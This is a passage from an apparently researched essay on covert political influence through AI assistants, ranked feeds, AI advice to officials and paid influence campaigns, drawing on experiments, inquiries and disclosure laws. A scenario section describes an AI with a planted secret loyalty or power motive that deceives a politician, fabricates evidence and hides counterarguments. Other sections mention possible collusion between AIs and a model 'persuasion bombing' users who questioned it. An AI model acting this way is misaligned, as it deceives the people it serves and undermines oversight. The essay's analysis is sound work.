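| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 0–100 scale, the covert chatbot moved people by a little under 1 point and the open conversation moved them by 9 points. The 9-point shift is close to what other experiments with persuasive chatbots have found, so these participants were not unusually hard to persuade.

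The covert effect may well be zero. With three groups of equal size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's starting views would narrow that margin, but an estimate of 0.034 would still be hard to tell from chance. Without that adjustment, the largest plausible effect would be about 0.12, a third of the effect of one open conversation.

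The design avoids the common criticism that persuasion experiments use a captive audience. Velez and colleagues make this criticism, arguing that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy because a chatbot cannot force its users into a political debate.

### Few openings or weak arguments

The average could be small because few people gave the chatbot an opening, or because its hidden arguments were weak even when it had one. Different combinations would produce exactly the same result:

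| Share of users who met the covert argument | Average effect on each of them, in standard deviations | The same on a 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.034 | 0.9 points |
| 50% | 0.068 | 1.7 points |
| 25% | 0.14 | 3.4 points |
| 9% | 0.36 | 9 points |

If the last row is closest to the truth, covert persuasion works as well as open persuasion, but opportunities for it are rare. An owner could then gain much more influence by choosing subjects that people already ask about, or by slanting answers on fifty issues instead of one. Election season would also create more opportunities, since voters like Taylor raise the topic themselves. If the first row is closest, more opportunities would add little, because each one has so little effect.

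Hidden arguments are probably weaker. The AI in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues seemed to persuade people largely by making many factual claims. If an assistant answered a question about an electricity bill with dozens of claims about tax policy, users would notice the slant. To keep its slant hidden, an assistant has to make fewer political claims, so it loses much of what makes AI persuasive.

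Timing may also explain part of the gap. The open conversation came at the end, while some of the covert arguments must have come weeks before. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, more than 40% of a chatbot's effect had faded after five weeks. Fading would also limit an assistant's effect over several years. If covert persuasion added 0.034 standard deviations every eight weeks and half of the accumulated effect faded in that time, the total would level off at about 0.07 standard deviations, or less than 2 points on a 0–100 scale.

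The chatbot's task was also hard because it always argued against what the person already believed. A real political actor could focus on people with no opinion, or give its existing supporters reasons to care more. Even a 1-point shift could matter in a close vote if it reached enough people.

### Experiments that forced the topic

Laboratory studies can help to separate these explanations, because they ensure that the assistant has a chance to influence people. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested ways to continue and that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Independent judges found that people who wrote with the assistant were more likely to argue for its side. Their answers in a survey afterwards had also shifted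 towards that side.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up in two experiments with 2,582 people, who wrote about public issues such as standardised testing and the death penalty. The writers' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most did not notice that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect.

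The extra information in the suggestions did not fully explain the change either. Perhaps people came to believe what they had written because they had written it. Suggested wording would then be an unusual kind of persuasion, since the user helps to produce the argument and has less reason to argue back. This explanation would also fit Tomaino's suggestion that whether people adopt AI's biases depends on how they interact with it as well as on how good its arguments are.

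Jillian Fisher and colleagues (2025) had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk to a chatbot with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no added slant. The participants gave opinions on obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, and then acted as a mayor dividing money between services like education and public safety. Those who talked to a slanted chatbot moved towards its side on both tasks, even when it opposed their own party. Wise and colleagues note in their account of the study that recognising the bias offered little protection. Knowing more about AI helped only weakly. The slanted chatbots differed mainly in framing, with the liberal one stressing fairness and the conservative one stressing security.

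The defence-spending experiment used a more familiar subject. In 2024 Wise and colleagues had 336 Americans exchange at least six messages with a chatbot that argued for higher spending, argued for lower spending or stayed neutral. All three versions of the chatbot used the same accurate budget facts. Participants rated their preferred level of spending on an eight-point scale before and after the conversation.

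Compared with the neutral chatbot, the one arguing for more spending raised support by 0.43 points, or about 6 points on a 0–100 scale. The one arguing for less lowered it by 0.19 points, or about 3 on a 0–100 scale, which could be due to chance. Opinions on schools, crime prevention and other spending did not change significantly. The analysis left out 178 people who had dropped out, lost their connection or sent too few messages. If some of them left because the chatbot annoyed them, the result overstates how persuasive the chatbots were.

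Wise and colleagues also report a backfire effect, in which some people moved further away from a chatbot that clashed with their values, but results from the neutral group cast doubt on this. Among conservatives, 12 of 35 wanted higher spending after talking to the chatbot that argued for cuts, but so did 9 of 35 after talking to the neutral one. Among liberals, 37% raised their preferred spending after hearing the case for more of it, compared with 13% after a neutral chat, and a slightly smaller share lowered it. On these figures, an actor has little reason to fear that slanted advice will push its opponents further away.

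The chatbot that argued for more defence spending had an effect of about 0.39 standard deviations, similar to that of the open conversation in the eight-week experiment. The writing assistants also changed attitudes, although most people did not notice their bias. Hidden slant can therefore work when people are considering the topic, which suggests that a lack of opportunities to introduce the slant explains a good part of the eight-week result.

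It probably doesn't explain all of it. The defence chatbots were instructed to steer people to the topic and persuade them over at least six messages, and nobody had come to them for anything else. An everyday assistant that behaved this way would soon seem odd. The laboratory studies also used topics that were obscure or that participants had just started thinking about, and measured opinions minutes later. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues more generally that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than the experiments suggest.

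Writing tools may be an exception. Someone writing a letter about a tax has already chosen a political topic, so the assistant doesn't have to introduce one or wait for one to come up. However, none of the writing experiments followed people for weeks, and a person who writes one political letter a year would rarely encounter the slant.

### Ranking a feed

A social media feed, by contrast, can show people politics whenever they open the app. Germain Gauthier and colleagues measured the effect of this in a 2023 experiment on X, published in *Nature* in 2026. They randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users to spend seven weeks with either the feed chosen by X's algorithm or a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed.

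People who switched from the time-ordered feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several questions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They also took a more negative view of the criminal investigations into Trump. Neither their party identification nor their hostility to the other party changed significantly.

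The algorithm showed people more conservative posts and fewer posts from traditional news outlets. Some users began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after the algorithm was switched off, which probably explains why switching it off had no comparable opposite effect. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram replaced people's usual feeds for three months around the 2020 US election and found no detectable change in their political attitudes, possibly because the algorithms behind those feeds had already influenced whom they followed.

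The shift on X looks larger than the 1 point from the covert chatbot over a similar period, but the X result concerns which issues people think are important, while the chatbot result concerns which side of a policy they choose. It is usually easier to change which issues people think are important. The X experiment also does not establish that anyone designed the algorithm to favour conservatives. An algorithm that promotes whatever gets the most reactions could have the same result if conservative activists were better at getting reactions.

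Deliberately re-ranking posts can also affect how people feel about the other party. In a 2025 experiment with 1,256 participants, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension and a language model to move posts hostile to the other party, or to democratic norms, up or down in people's feeds on X. Over ten days, participants became about 2 points colder towards the other party on a 0–100 scale if these posts were moved up, and about 2 points warmer if they were moved down. The researchers did this without X's help, so a platform's owner could do it too.

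Feeds and assistants also depend on different kinds of trust. An assistant's user has to believe the assistant at least a little, while someone scrolling a feed only has to believe the people who wrote the posts. Those people are usually sincere and may not know that the ranking favours them, so the feed's owner can influence readers through them without recruiting them.

An actor that owned both a feed and an assistant could use the feed to make up for the assistant's main weakness, which is that it can influence people on a topic only when they ask about it. If posts about the data-centre tax began to appear near the top of people's feeds, more of them would ask the assistant about the tax, and its answers could then influence them. None of these experiments tested a feed and an assistant together.

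## AI advice to officials and their staff

Most people seldom ask an assistant about politics, but officials and their staff have political questions every working day. A council member voting on a data-centre tax might ask an assistant to summarise a long consultation, draft questions for a hearing and list the arguments on each side. Each request gives whoever controls the assistant a chance to influence the vote.

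Changing a policy can take far fewer people when AI persuades officials rather than the public. If a council is split five to four, one member can reverse the result by switching sides, whereas a 1-point shift in public opinion might change nothing. Members who never use AI may still rely on a briefing that an aide wrote with it. If that briefing is all a member reads about how many jobs a proposed tax would eliminate, one wrong number could decide the vote.

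AI advice can change a legislator's position without changing their values. A legislator who cares about employment will probably oppose a tax if they believe it would eliminate 2,000 jobs in their region. Officials have some protection that most voters lack, because colleagues, civil servants and lobbyists will point out mistakes. This protects them much less if all of those people use the same AI.

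### The adviser who seemed disloyal

Someone who has run tabletop exercises based on *AI 2027* wrote a scenario in early 2026 about how this could go wrong. An AI wants a busy politician to believe that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. The AI makes the accusation in its usual helpful tone, and over the next month other evidence seems to confirm it:

- The chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work and is leaving a lot of his work to his own AI.
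- A think tank publishes a report, with compelling graphs, showing that the adviser's foreign policy suggestions have consistently been wrong. An AI fabricated it.
- Constituents send a flood of emails about the very issue the adviser said to ignore. Some are real and some are fake, and algorithms have amplified them all.

When the politician asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI supplies the weakest counterarguments it can find.

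The politician has good reason to listen. They once dismissed the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. The AI then spent hours helping to limit the political damage. It has made many other surprising claims that turned out to be true, so this one doesn't stand out as needing a check.

The scenario assumes an AI that does every remote job better than humans and is trying hard to deceive, and that nobody has taken precautions against it. The AI's motive could be its own pursuit of power or a secret loyalty that someone, such as a foreign government, planted during training. The false claim is only slightly outside what the politician would normally accept, so the AI would not need unlimited powers of persuasion. The scenario's author doubts that an AI could convince people that 1 + 1 = 3.

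### Four sources with one origin

A politician who hears the same advice from an AI assistant, the chief of staff, a think tank and constituents seems to have four sources. Their agreement means much less if one party is behind them all, as with a crowd of fake accounts.

Suppose the politician initially sees a 1% chance that the adviser is disloyal, and that each source, taken alone, should multiply the odds by five.

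| What the four sources really are | Chance of disloyalty the politician should infer |
|---|---|
| Four independent sources | 86% |
| One honest source, repeated four times | 4.8% |
| One source that would accuse the adviser whether or not he was guilty | 1% |

The politician would reason as if the first row were true when the last row was true. Checking the claim against a second and third source would make this mistake worse, because each check would seem to confirm the claim.

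The chief of staff might be honest, and might even be right that the adviser has been leaving work to his AI. Many loyal people would be doing the same by then. The AI only has to supply the sinister interpretation. This is harder to guard against than a forged document, because the politician could question the chief of staff closely and find no lie.

Falsely accusing a person is risky for the AI because the accused can answer. The adviser knows the politician well and has every reason to object. According to the scenario, someone hurt by a lie could still fail to correct it, because a single conversation would be one argument against many. That may be true, but a lie about a policy would be safer for the AI. If a briefing left out a cheaper alternative to the tax, perhaps nobody in the office would know that anything was missing.

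A rival AI could also expose the lie, but we may not be able to count on this, because different AIs might collude or be unable to see each other's work. A politician who saw two AIs disagree might keep trusting the more familiar one. Using a second company's assistant would still help if the two assistants did not share a loyalty, but both might cite the same fabricated think-tank report.

### Whether AI advisers would be worse than human ones

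In the online discussion of the scenario, a critic pointed out that politicians already depend on biased advisers. Technical experts exaggerate the threats in their field, and many have political leanings. These experts have a lot of influence, and politicians trust them too much or too little, but this has not destroyed democracies. The critic expected AI advice to cause similar problems, unless events became so confusing that leaders had to defer to their advisers on nearly everything. The critic also expected developers to control their models' answers on the biggest questions, such as whether AIs are misaligned.

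The scenario's author replied that human advisers have done limited damage because each could influence only a few decision-makers. Those decision-makers also did most of the important thinking themselves, including asking what the adviser had to gain and talking to people who disagreed. An AI could advise many officials at once. It would also work as an executive assistant, summarising documents and conversations, so it could weaken counterevidence before an official saw it. The harm might come from many small decisions, none catastrophic alone.

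An energy lobbyist may be as biased as any AI, but an official's AI may also summarise the letter from the environmental group on the other side. If a thousand officials each have a different human adviser, many of the advisers' biases cancel out, but if the officials all use one model, its bias pushes every decision in the same direction.

The critic then said that the two had been imagining AIs of different abilities, and agreed that officials would be tempted to defer to the more capable one on every question of strategy. But the critic thought it misleading to call this persuasion. The politician in the story believes the AI because it has usually been right, and the AI doesn't need to be especially good at arguing.

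If AI advice sways officials mainly because they defer to it, a leading actor's ability to persuade better than its rivals (premise 1) matters less than having the adviser that officials find most useful. Teaching officials to spot rhetorical tricks would do little to protect them from a plain, polite and false summary, but having someone check the summary against the original document could help a lot.

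### How much governments already use AI

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the US government for Congress. According to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), 11 agencies reported 571 uses of AI in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Their uses of generative AI, which writes text or makes images, rose from 32 to 282.

These are counts of applications, so we can't tell from them how many officials used each one or whether any of the applications gave policy advice. ExecutiveGov reports that GAO saw potential for generative AI to improve written communication and help staff find information. Both are ordinary office tasks, but someone who finds and summarises information for a minister strongly influences what the minister knows.

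In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would join Google's generative AI inside the Pentagon's network, and that leading AI models would soon be on every classified and unclassified network in the department. Six months earlier, Grok had searched for its owner's opinions before answering political questions. That record is awkward for a system advising the government, though it does not mean Grok would slant military advice.

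Some offices have rules for checking what AI produces. The Government Accountability Office requires its staff to review AI-generated content before it informs their audits, and to base that content on sources they can verify. The second requirement matters because even a careful reviewer can find a false statement plausible.

The evidence on whether officials would catch bad AI advice comes from students, management consultants and one police force. It shows errors passing unchecked, but not that anyone has deliberately steered an official through an AI assistant.

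### An assistant that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to ignore a bad adviser. In three experiments, 671 American students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then got advice on five of them, usually in a short conversation with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up.

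The assistant answered the first four questions all correctly for some students and all incorrectly for others. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the student. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did. The table shows how many of the students who had conversations adopted the assistant's answer to the fifth question.

| Fifth question | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
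|---|---|---|
| Student unsure, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Student confident and correct, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Student confident and correct, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference. The bad assistant's apparent advantage in the last row could easily be chance. About 40% of students in the first two rows would have been expected to switch anyway because they were so unsure, compared with only about 3% in the last two rows.

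The students who got no feedback resisted some of the false claims. In the third experiment, when they disagreed with the assistant on one of the first four questions, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Yet rejecting its false claims did not make them more suspicious of it on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

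Officials seldom get feedback that shows whether the advice they took was good. If a council rejects a tax on data centres, nobody will find out how many jobs the tax would have cost. An official could receive bad AI advice on such questions for years without learning that it was bad.

Feedback can also help a dishonest adviser, as the third row shows. After those students had seen the assistant proved right four times, it argued for a falsehood, and two thirds of them gave up a correct answer they had been about 95% sure of. The misled politician was in a similar position, having seen the AI proved right about the infrastructure bill. A leading actor could win trust in the way Barnes described, by giving accurate advice on matters officials can check, and lie only about a few important decisions.

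Students who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability got more answers right, but were not clearly harder to persuade. Students who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. Few of the students were real experts, however, so a senior economist reading a briefing on taxes might be harder to persuade than they were.

The students also struggled to tell mistakes from deceit. Those who learned that the assistant had been wrong four times rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely. An official who noticed that an assistant's advice was slanted might likewise report a software fault and keep using the assistant.

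In a fourth experiment, with adults recruited online, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. When the two disagreed on the first question, participants took GPT-5's advice 83% of the time and the human's 50% of the time. The human advisers had no special knowledge and often had to defend answers they thought were wrong, so the comparison is unfair to a politician's professional staff. Still, people relied heavily on the AI before it had any track record. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advice starts high and is mainly lost rather than gained.

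The participants in these experiments had nothing at stake and held all five conversations in one sitting. People whose careers depended on an answer would probably check it. But busy officials also handle many questions where a mistake seems unlikely to matter.

### Checking the assistant by asking it

One way to check an AI's advice is to ask the AI to justify it. Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, describes 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who tried this while using GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied all 4,339 of their prompts.

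When consultants questioned an answer, GPT-4 usually defended it, first with more statistics and comparisons. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be more transparent, but kept its original conclusion. After further questions it used a wider mix of tactics, showing its calculations, presenting its errors as minor and describing the work as a partnership. The researchers call this *persuasion bombing*.

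The finding is a little surprising, since people often complain that chatbots give in too easily. Both can be true because a model can tell a user "you are correct" and then explain why its recommendation still stands. This may be more effective than open disagreement because the user feels heard.

The education writer Stephen Downes objects that the study tested a model from 2023, and that the business problem may not have had a correct answer. If it did not, GPT-4 was defending a reasonable opinion. Asking a model to validate its answer can also prompt it to argue for that answer. These are good criticisms of the idea that the model was manipulating people, but they matter less for an official who asks an assistant whether it is sure and takes a fluent reply as confirmation.

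It is unclear how much the model's rhetorical tactics mattered, because a list of tactics doesn't show how often they worked. Accounts also differ on the size of the study. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) puts it at 244 consultants, and the difference may arise because only 72 of them tried to check the model's answers.

Newer models may hold their positions more firmly when told to. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, GPT-4.5 sometimes abandoned a false answer it was told to defend. GPT-5 never openly gave up its position in 702 conversations, although the researchers had by then removed some of the questions whose false answers were hardest to defend.

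Kellogg and colleagues recommend checking facts outside the chat and using separate AI "judges" to criticise the first model's output. Outside checks would help against both errors and deliberate slant. AI judges would catch many errors, but a judge built on the same model might share its hidden loyalty, and then the official would not have a second independent source.

### The football match that never happened

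In 2025, an AI's error spread through a British police force. The Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv was due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November. On 16 October, a group that advises the city council on event safety decided that Maccabi's fans should not attend. West Midlands Police had recommended this, largely because of violence around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam the year before.

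After public criticism, the group met again on 24 October to reconsider the question, and the police gave it a written report. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, lists eight inaccuracies in that report. One was a reference to a November 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. An interviewee told the inspectors that the reference came from a search with Microsoft's Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination".

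The invented match cannot have caused the original decision, because it first appeared eight days later. But *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a parliamentary inquiry report by the Home Affairs Committee, found that Copilot had also produced some of the police's key claims about Amsterdam. A letter that a police commander sent to the group's chair on 10 October already contained some AI-derived information. The letter described people being thrown into the river and disorder aimed at Muslim communities, but it is not clear which of its claims came from Copilot. Dutch police told the inspectors that the person thrown into the water was a Maccabi supporter.

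People also made many mistakes without AI. An officer threw away his handwritten notes of a meeting with the Dutch police, and the chief constable later admitted that the report's figure of 5,000 Dutch officers was a "professional assumption". The police also had evidence of real dangers, including intelligence that some local people planned to arm themselves. Cooke found that the oral briefings before the decision were broadly accurate, but that the inaccuracies in the letter would have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban. The group might well have made the same decision even if nobody had used Copilot.

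Several people could have stopped the errors but didn't. Some of the report's material had not passed through the force's intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence had no part in preparing it. The Home Affairs Committee criticised the advisory group for failing to challenge the police, even though the events in Amsterdam were on the public record. Each time someone more senior repeated a claim, it gained authority and became harder to trace.

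When MPs asked about the match, the chief constable did not know where it had come from. In December he denied that AI was responsible, and in January he told them the force did not use AI. He corrected this six days later. The committee accepted that he had not intended to mislead it, because colleagues who knew about Copilot had not told him. In August 2026 the IOPC, which investigates police conduct in England and Wales, said it was investigating him, three officers and a staff member. The staff member is alleged to have taken inaccurate information from AI searches and done nothing to keep it out of briefings. The investigation may not lead to disciplinary action.

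There is no sign that anyone wanted Copilot to influence the ban. But the case shows that AI-generated claims can reach a public decision through officials who sincerely present them as police intelligence. It also shows the value of GAO's rule about verifiable sources, since anyone who looked up the West Ham match would have found that it didn't exist.

Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had affected the police's assessment, with officers giving too much weight to evidence that fitted what they already believed about Maccabi's fans. That may be why nobody questioned the invented match. A leading actor could exploit the same bias by giving officials false reasons for something they already wanted to do. Changing their existing views would be harder, and the AI in the scenario does this when it makes a politician distrust a longtime adviser.

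## Whether the hidden actor stays hidden

An official may never notice one slanted claim in a briefing. But a leading actor that wants lasting power needs many such successes, and each one gives somebody another chance to discover the actor. Whether the actor stays hidden for long enough (premise 4) depends on how likely discovery is and how much it would harm the actor.

### Who could give the actor away

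| Route | Who must keep the secret | Traces | Who could find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human intermediary | Anyone who knows about a payment or an approach | Payments, contracts, similar posts by many people | Journalists, election authorities, the intermediaries themselves |
| Undisclosed message | The people or AI agents sending it | Advertising records, account data, recipients' copies | Platforms, researchers, the company whose AI wrote it |
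| Astroturfing | The operators and any firm they hire | Accounts that act alike, "senders" who sent nothing | Platforms, researchers, officials who contact the senders |
| Embedded advice | The few people who can change the model | Internal records, answers that differ between users or assistants | Staff, auditors, rival companies, users who compare answers |

Embedded advice needs the fewest people to keep quiet, and outsiders see little of it because each answer goes to one user. However, the evidence is all in the company's records, so a single engineer with access to them might be able to prove everything. In a campaign with hundreds of paid intermediaries, many people could talk, but most know only about their own deal. If the actor behind the effort is an AI working alone, there may be no human insiders to confess.

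Payments can leave good evidence. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, describes more than 80 influencers on X who had likely taken money over more than a year to promote particular articles, most of which favoured the AI industry. The marketing firm Urban Legend appears to have organised the campaigns. It pays creators by results, such as clicks, so it has to track which creator sent each reader. The investigation used public signs of this tracking to connect over 8,000 posts, most of them not about AI.

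One post was openly an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. WIRED separately reported that the group was paying influencers to promote American AI and warn about China's, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. For most of the posts Model Republic found, though, public evidence points to the marketing firm but not to its client.

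### Finding the operation but not the principal

Investigators can detect an operation without learning who runs it, or learn who runs it without learning who pays for it, as with the accounts that took Nvidia's side. The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms* summarises a New York Times report on at least 304 fake accounts on TikTok. A university laboratory found a dozen more on several platforms, and a security analyst found nine on YouTube, but these counts don't identify who is behind the accounts.

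It can be hard even to prove that AI was involved. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) examined 112 articles by the fact-checking charity Full Fact that raised the possibility of AI involvement. Full Fact was certain that AI had played a part in only 33 of these cases, and almost certain in another 13.

A principal can also be on the public record without its audience knowing. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) used election filings to trace advertisements with apparently opposite politics to one source. One praised a Utah Democrat for fighting "MAGA", Donald Trump's movement, and another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both. It is a super PAC, a committee that can raise unlimited sums for political spending, and it opposes AI regulation that it thinks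 would hold back innovation. It had received $125 million from Brockman, his wife, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders.

A rival network, Public First Action, supports AI safety rules and received $40 million from Anthropic. It also funded separate groups for Democratic and Republican candidates, and their advertisements praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience. None of the advertisements Koltai describes from either network mentioned AI.

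Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) calls this kind of spending "an open effort" to elect sympathetic candidates. It puts the industry's donations at more than $180 million, including money for groups that don't have to name their donors. A voter could look up Leading the Future's donors, but someone watching a 30-second advertisement has little reason to. A leading actor may therefore not need to hide if its audience never hears what journalists have found.

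### How long the secret has to last

A plan that depends on a secret loyalty for years, like the one in Kastner's scenario, is much harder to hide than a campaign over a single vote. If an operation has a 5% chance of exposure each month, it has a 74% chance of staying hidden for six months, which might be enough to defeat the data-centre tax. Its chance of staying hidden falls to 29% over two years and 5% over five.

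Some real operations have lasted long enough to influence a vote. The accounts that took Nvidia's side lasted about a year, and the Zurich researchers' accounts lasted about four months. Undiscovered operations may have lasted longer, so we can't estimate the real monthly risk of exposure from these examples.

### Whether exposure undoes the opinions

People can keep using information after they learn it is false, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*. In experiments that Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published in 1994, participants read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many participants remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. They did so less when the reports gave another cause, such as arson.

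In a 2020 paper, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky pooled 32 studies with 6,527 people and found that, on average, corrections removed most but not quite all of the influence of misinformation. Corrections worked less well when the misinformation had come from a credible source, when people had seen it several times, or when the correction came late. A leading actor would benefit from these conditions if it worked through trusted people or repeated a claim through many accounts.

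Feelings can outlast the beliefs behind them. In experiments published in 2016, Emily Thorson gave people a damaging claim about a fictional politician and then corrected it. Even people who accepted the correction liked the politician less than people who had never read the claim. Thorson calls this effect a *belief echo*. Similarly, the politician in the scenario about the supposedly disloyal adviser might learn that the accusation was false and still feel uneasy around the adviser.

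These studies tested corrections of facts, but when a leading actor is exposed, people mainly learn who was behind a message. A resident who learns that an AI company paid for an argument against the data-centre tax still does not know whether the tax would lead to job losses. The resident might reasonably trust the argument less without rejecting it. Users of a slanted assistant would have a harder problem, because they might not know which of their opinions came from its slanted answers.

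Exposure also has to reach the people the operation reached. If a news story reaches a fifth of them and removes half of the effect on each, 90% of the total effect remains. Even if it removed the whole effect on them, 80% would remain. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, a second AI more than reversed the first one's effect, but it talked to every participant soon afterwards, which a newspaper cannot do.

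Exposing the actor may therefore leave many of the changed opinions in place, at least for a while. But most of the effect of an AI conversation fades within months anyway, so the actor gains more by delaying exposure until after a decision than by staying hidden forever.

### Whether exposure punishes the principal

People may keep an opinion they were persuaded of and still think less of whoever paid for the persuasion. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, measured how people judge campaigns that use AI openly. They asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to name a political or social issue that mattered to them. Participants then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue and wanted to talk to people, but they didn't talk to the campaign themselves. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign planned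 to inform or persuade people, and whether a human or an AI chatbot would do the talking.

The table gives the average change in participants' ratings on seven-point scales.

| Rating | Persuading instead of informing, US / UK | AI instead of a human, US / UK |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | −0.18 / −0.23 | 0.02 / −0.03 |
| Threat to freedom | 0.87 / 0.79 | 0.19 / 0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
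| Positive impact | −0.30 / −0.31 | −0.44 / −0.31 |
| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | 0.42 / 0.56 | 0.38 / 0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation | 0.38 / 0.40 | 0.55 / 0.48 |

Of the four differences in willingness to take part, only the British penalty for persuasion is statistically significant. All the differences on other measures are significant. Using AI damaged the organisation's reputation somewhat more than trying to persuade did. The reputation of an organisation that used AI to persuade was rated 0.93 points lower in the US, and 0.88 lower in the UK, than that of one that used a human to inform, which is about 15 points on a 0–100 scale.

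Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected AI use to hurt an organisation more when it was trying to persuade people than when it was only informing them, but it did not. In the UK, using AI lowered the organisation's score by about 0.63 points when it only wanted to inform and 0.33 when it wanted to persuade. The drop was larger among people who saw AI as riskier, by 0.13 points in the US and 0.17 in the UK for each extra point on a seven-point scale of perceived risk.

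These penalties are large enough to worry a company that depends on its reputation. But the campaigns in the experiment were open about their methods, and a company caught hiding might face a stronger reaction because it had also deceived people. On the other hand, participants were judging opponents on an issue they cared strongly about, and they only had to fill in a survey. People who disapprove do not always change their vote or stop using a product.

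A principal's popularity probably matters too. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reported in 2019 that correcting Trump's claims about crime made his supporters' beliefs more accurate but hardly changed their opinion of him. A distrusted AI company has few such supporters, but it also has less goodwill to lose. The mayor or union official who passed on its message may lose more, and seeing that could make others refuse to help.

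Some evidence suggests that open political spending has already hurt the AI industry. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (October 2026) reported that AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash from both parties. But changing tactics is a much smaller setback than giving up, and Entergy still built its power plant after reporters exposed the actors in New Orleans.

### What the law requires people to disclose

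Laws could shorten the time an actor stays hidden by requiring it to identify itself. Most new AI rules instead require it to disclose that AI was involved. The most important example is the European Union's AI Act. Its transparency duties, in Article 50, took effect on 2 August 2026.

According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers must ensure that people know when they are talking directly to an AI, unless this is obvious. They must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule. Organisations that use AI must visibly label deepfakes (realistic but false images, audio or video) and AI-written text that informs the public about matters such as politics. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

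AI-written text is exempt from visible labelling if someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it and either a knowledgeable person has reviewed its substance or an editor has approved it. A mayor's staff could therefore publish a speech written by an AI company's system without a label if they met these conditions. The law firm William Fry says that under the Commission's guidelines, the labelling duties don't apply to people who only pass on someone else's AI content and don't control the AI.

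Personal use is also exempt, but what counts as personal is unclear. The European Commission gives the example of someone who makes deepfakes and spreads them on social media in a personal capacity. William Fry reports that a deepfake criticising a local politician would not qualify, because it could influence public debate.

Article 5 of the same Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they significantly impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. *AI Act update*, from the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL, dates the ban to 2 February 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans on systems that make sexual images of children or of people who have not consented.

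The manipulation ban could in principle apply to any of the four routes, though it would be hard to prove that an accurate but one-sided answer about a tax had caused significant harm. Another EU law, on political advertising, is more useful for finding the principal. Since October 2025, it has required paid political messages to name their sponsor and whoever ultimately controls the sponsor. It can cover paid influencers, and messages about legislation as well as elections.

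The Express Tribune (2026) reported in May that 28 US states had laws on AI in political advertisements and that there was essentially no federal regulation. Most of the state laws require disclosure. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, a guide from the law firm Wiley, gives New Mexico and Mississippi as examples of states that require labels on deepfakes. Some other states ban deceptive impersonations altogether.

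Many of the laws are narrow. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* explains that California requires a disclosure only if the creator intended to harm a candidate or deceive voters. In 2025 a federal judge also struck down two other California laws on election deepfakes, one of them on free-speech grounds. A California law in force since 2019 bans using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to influence their vote in an election, but it would not cover bots trying to influence a council's vote on a tax.

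| Rule | Human intermediary | Undisclosed message | Astroturfing | Embedded advice |
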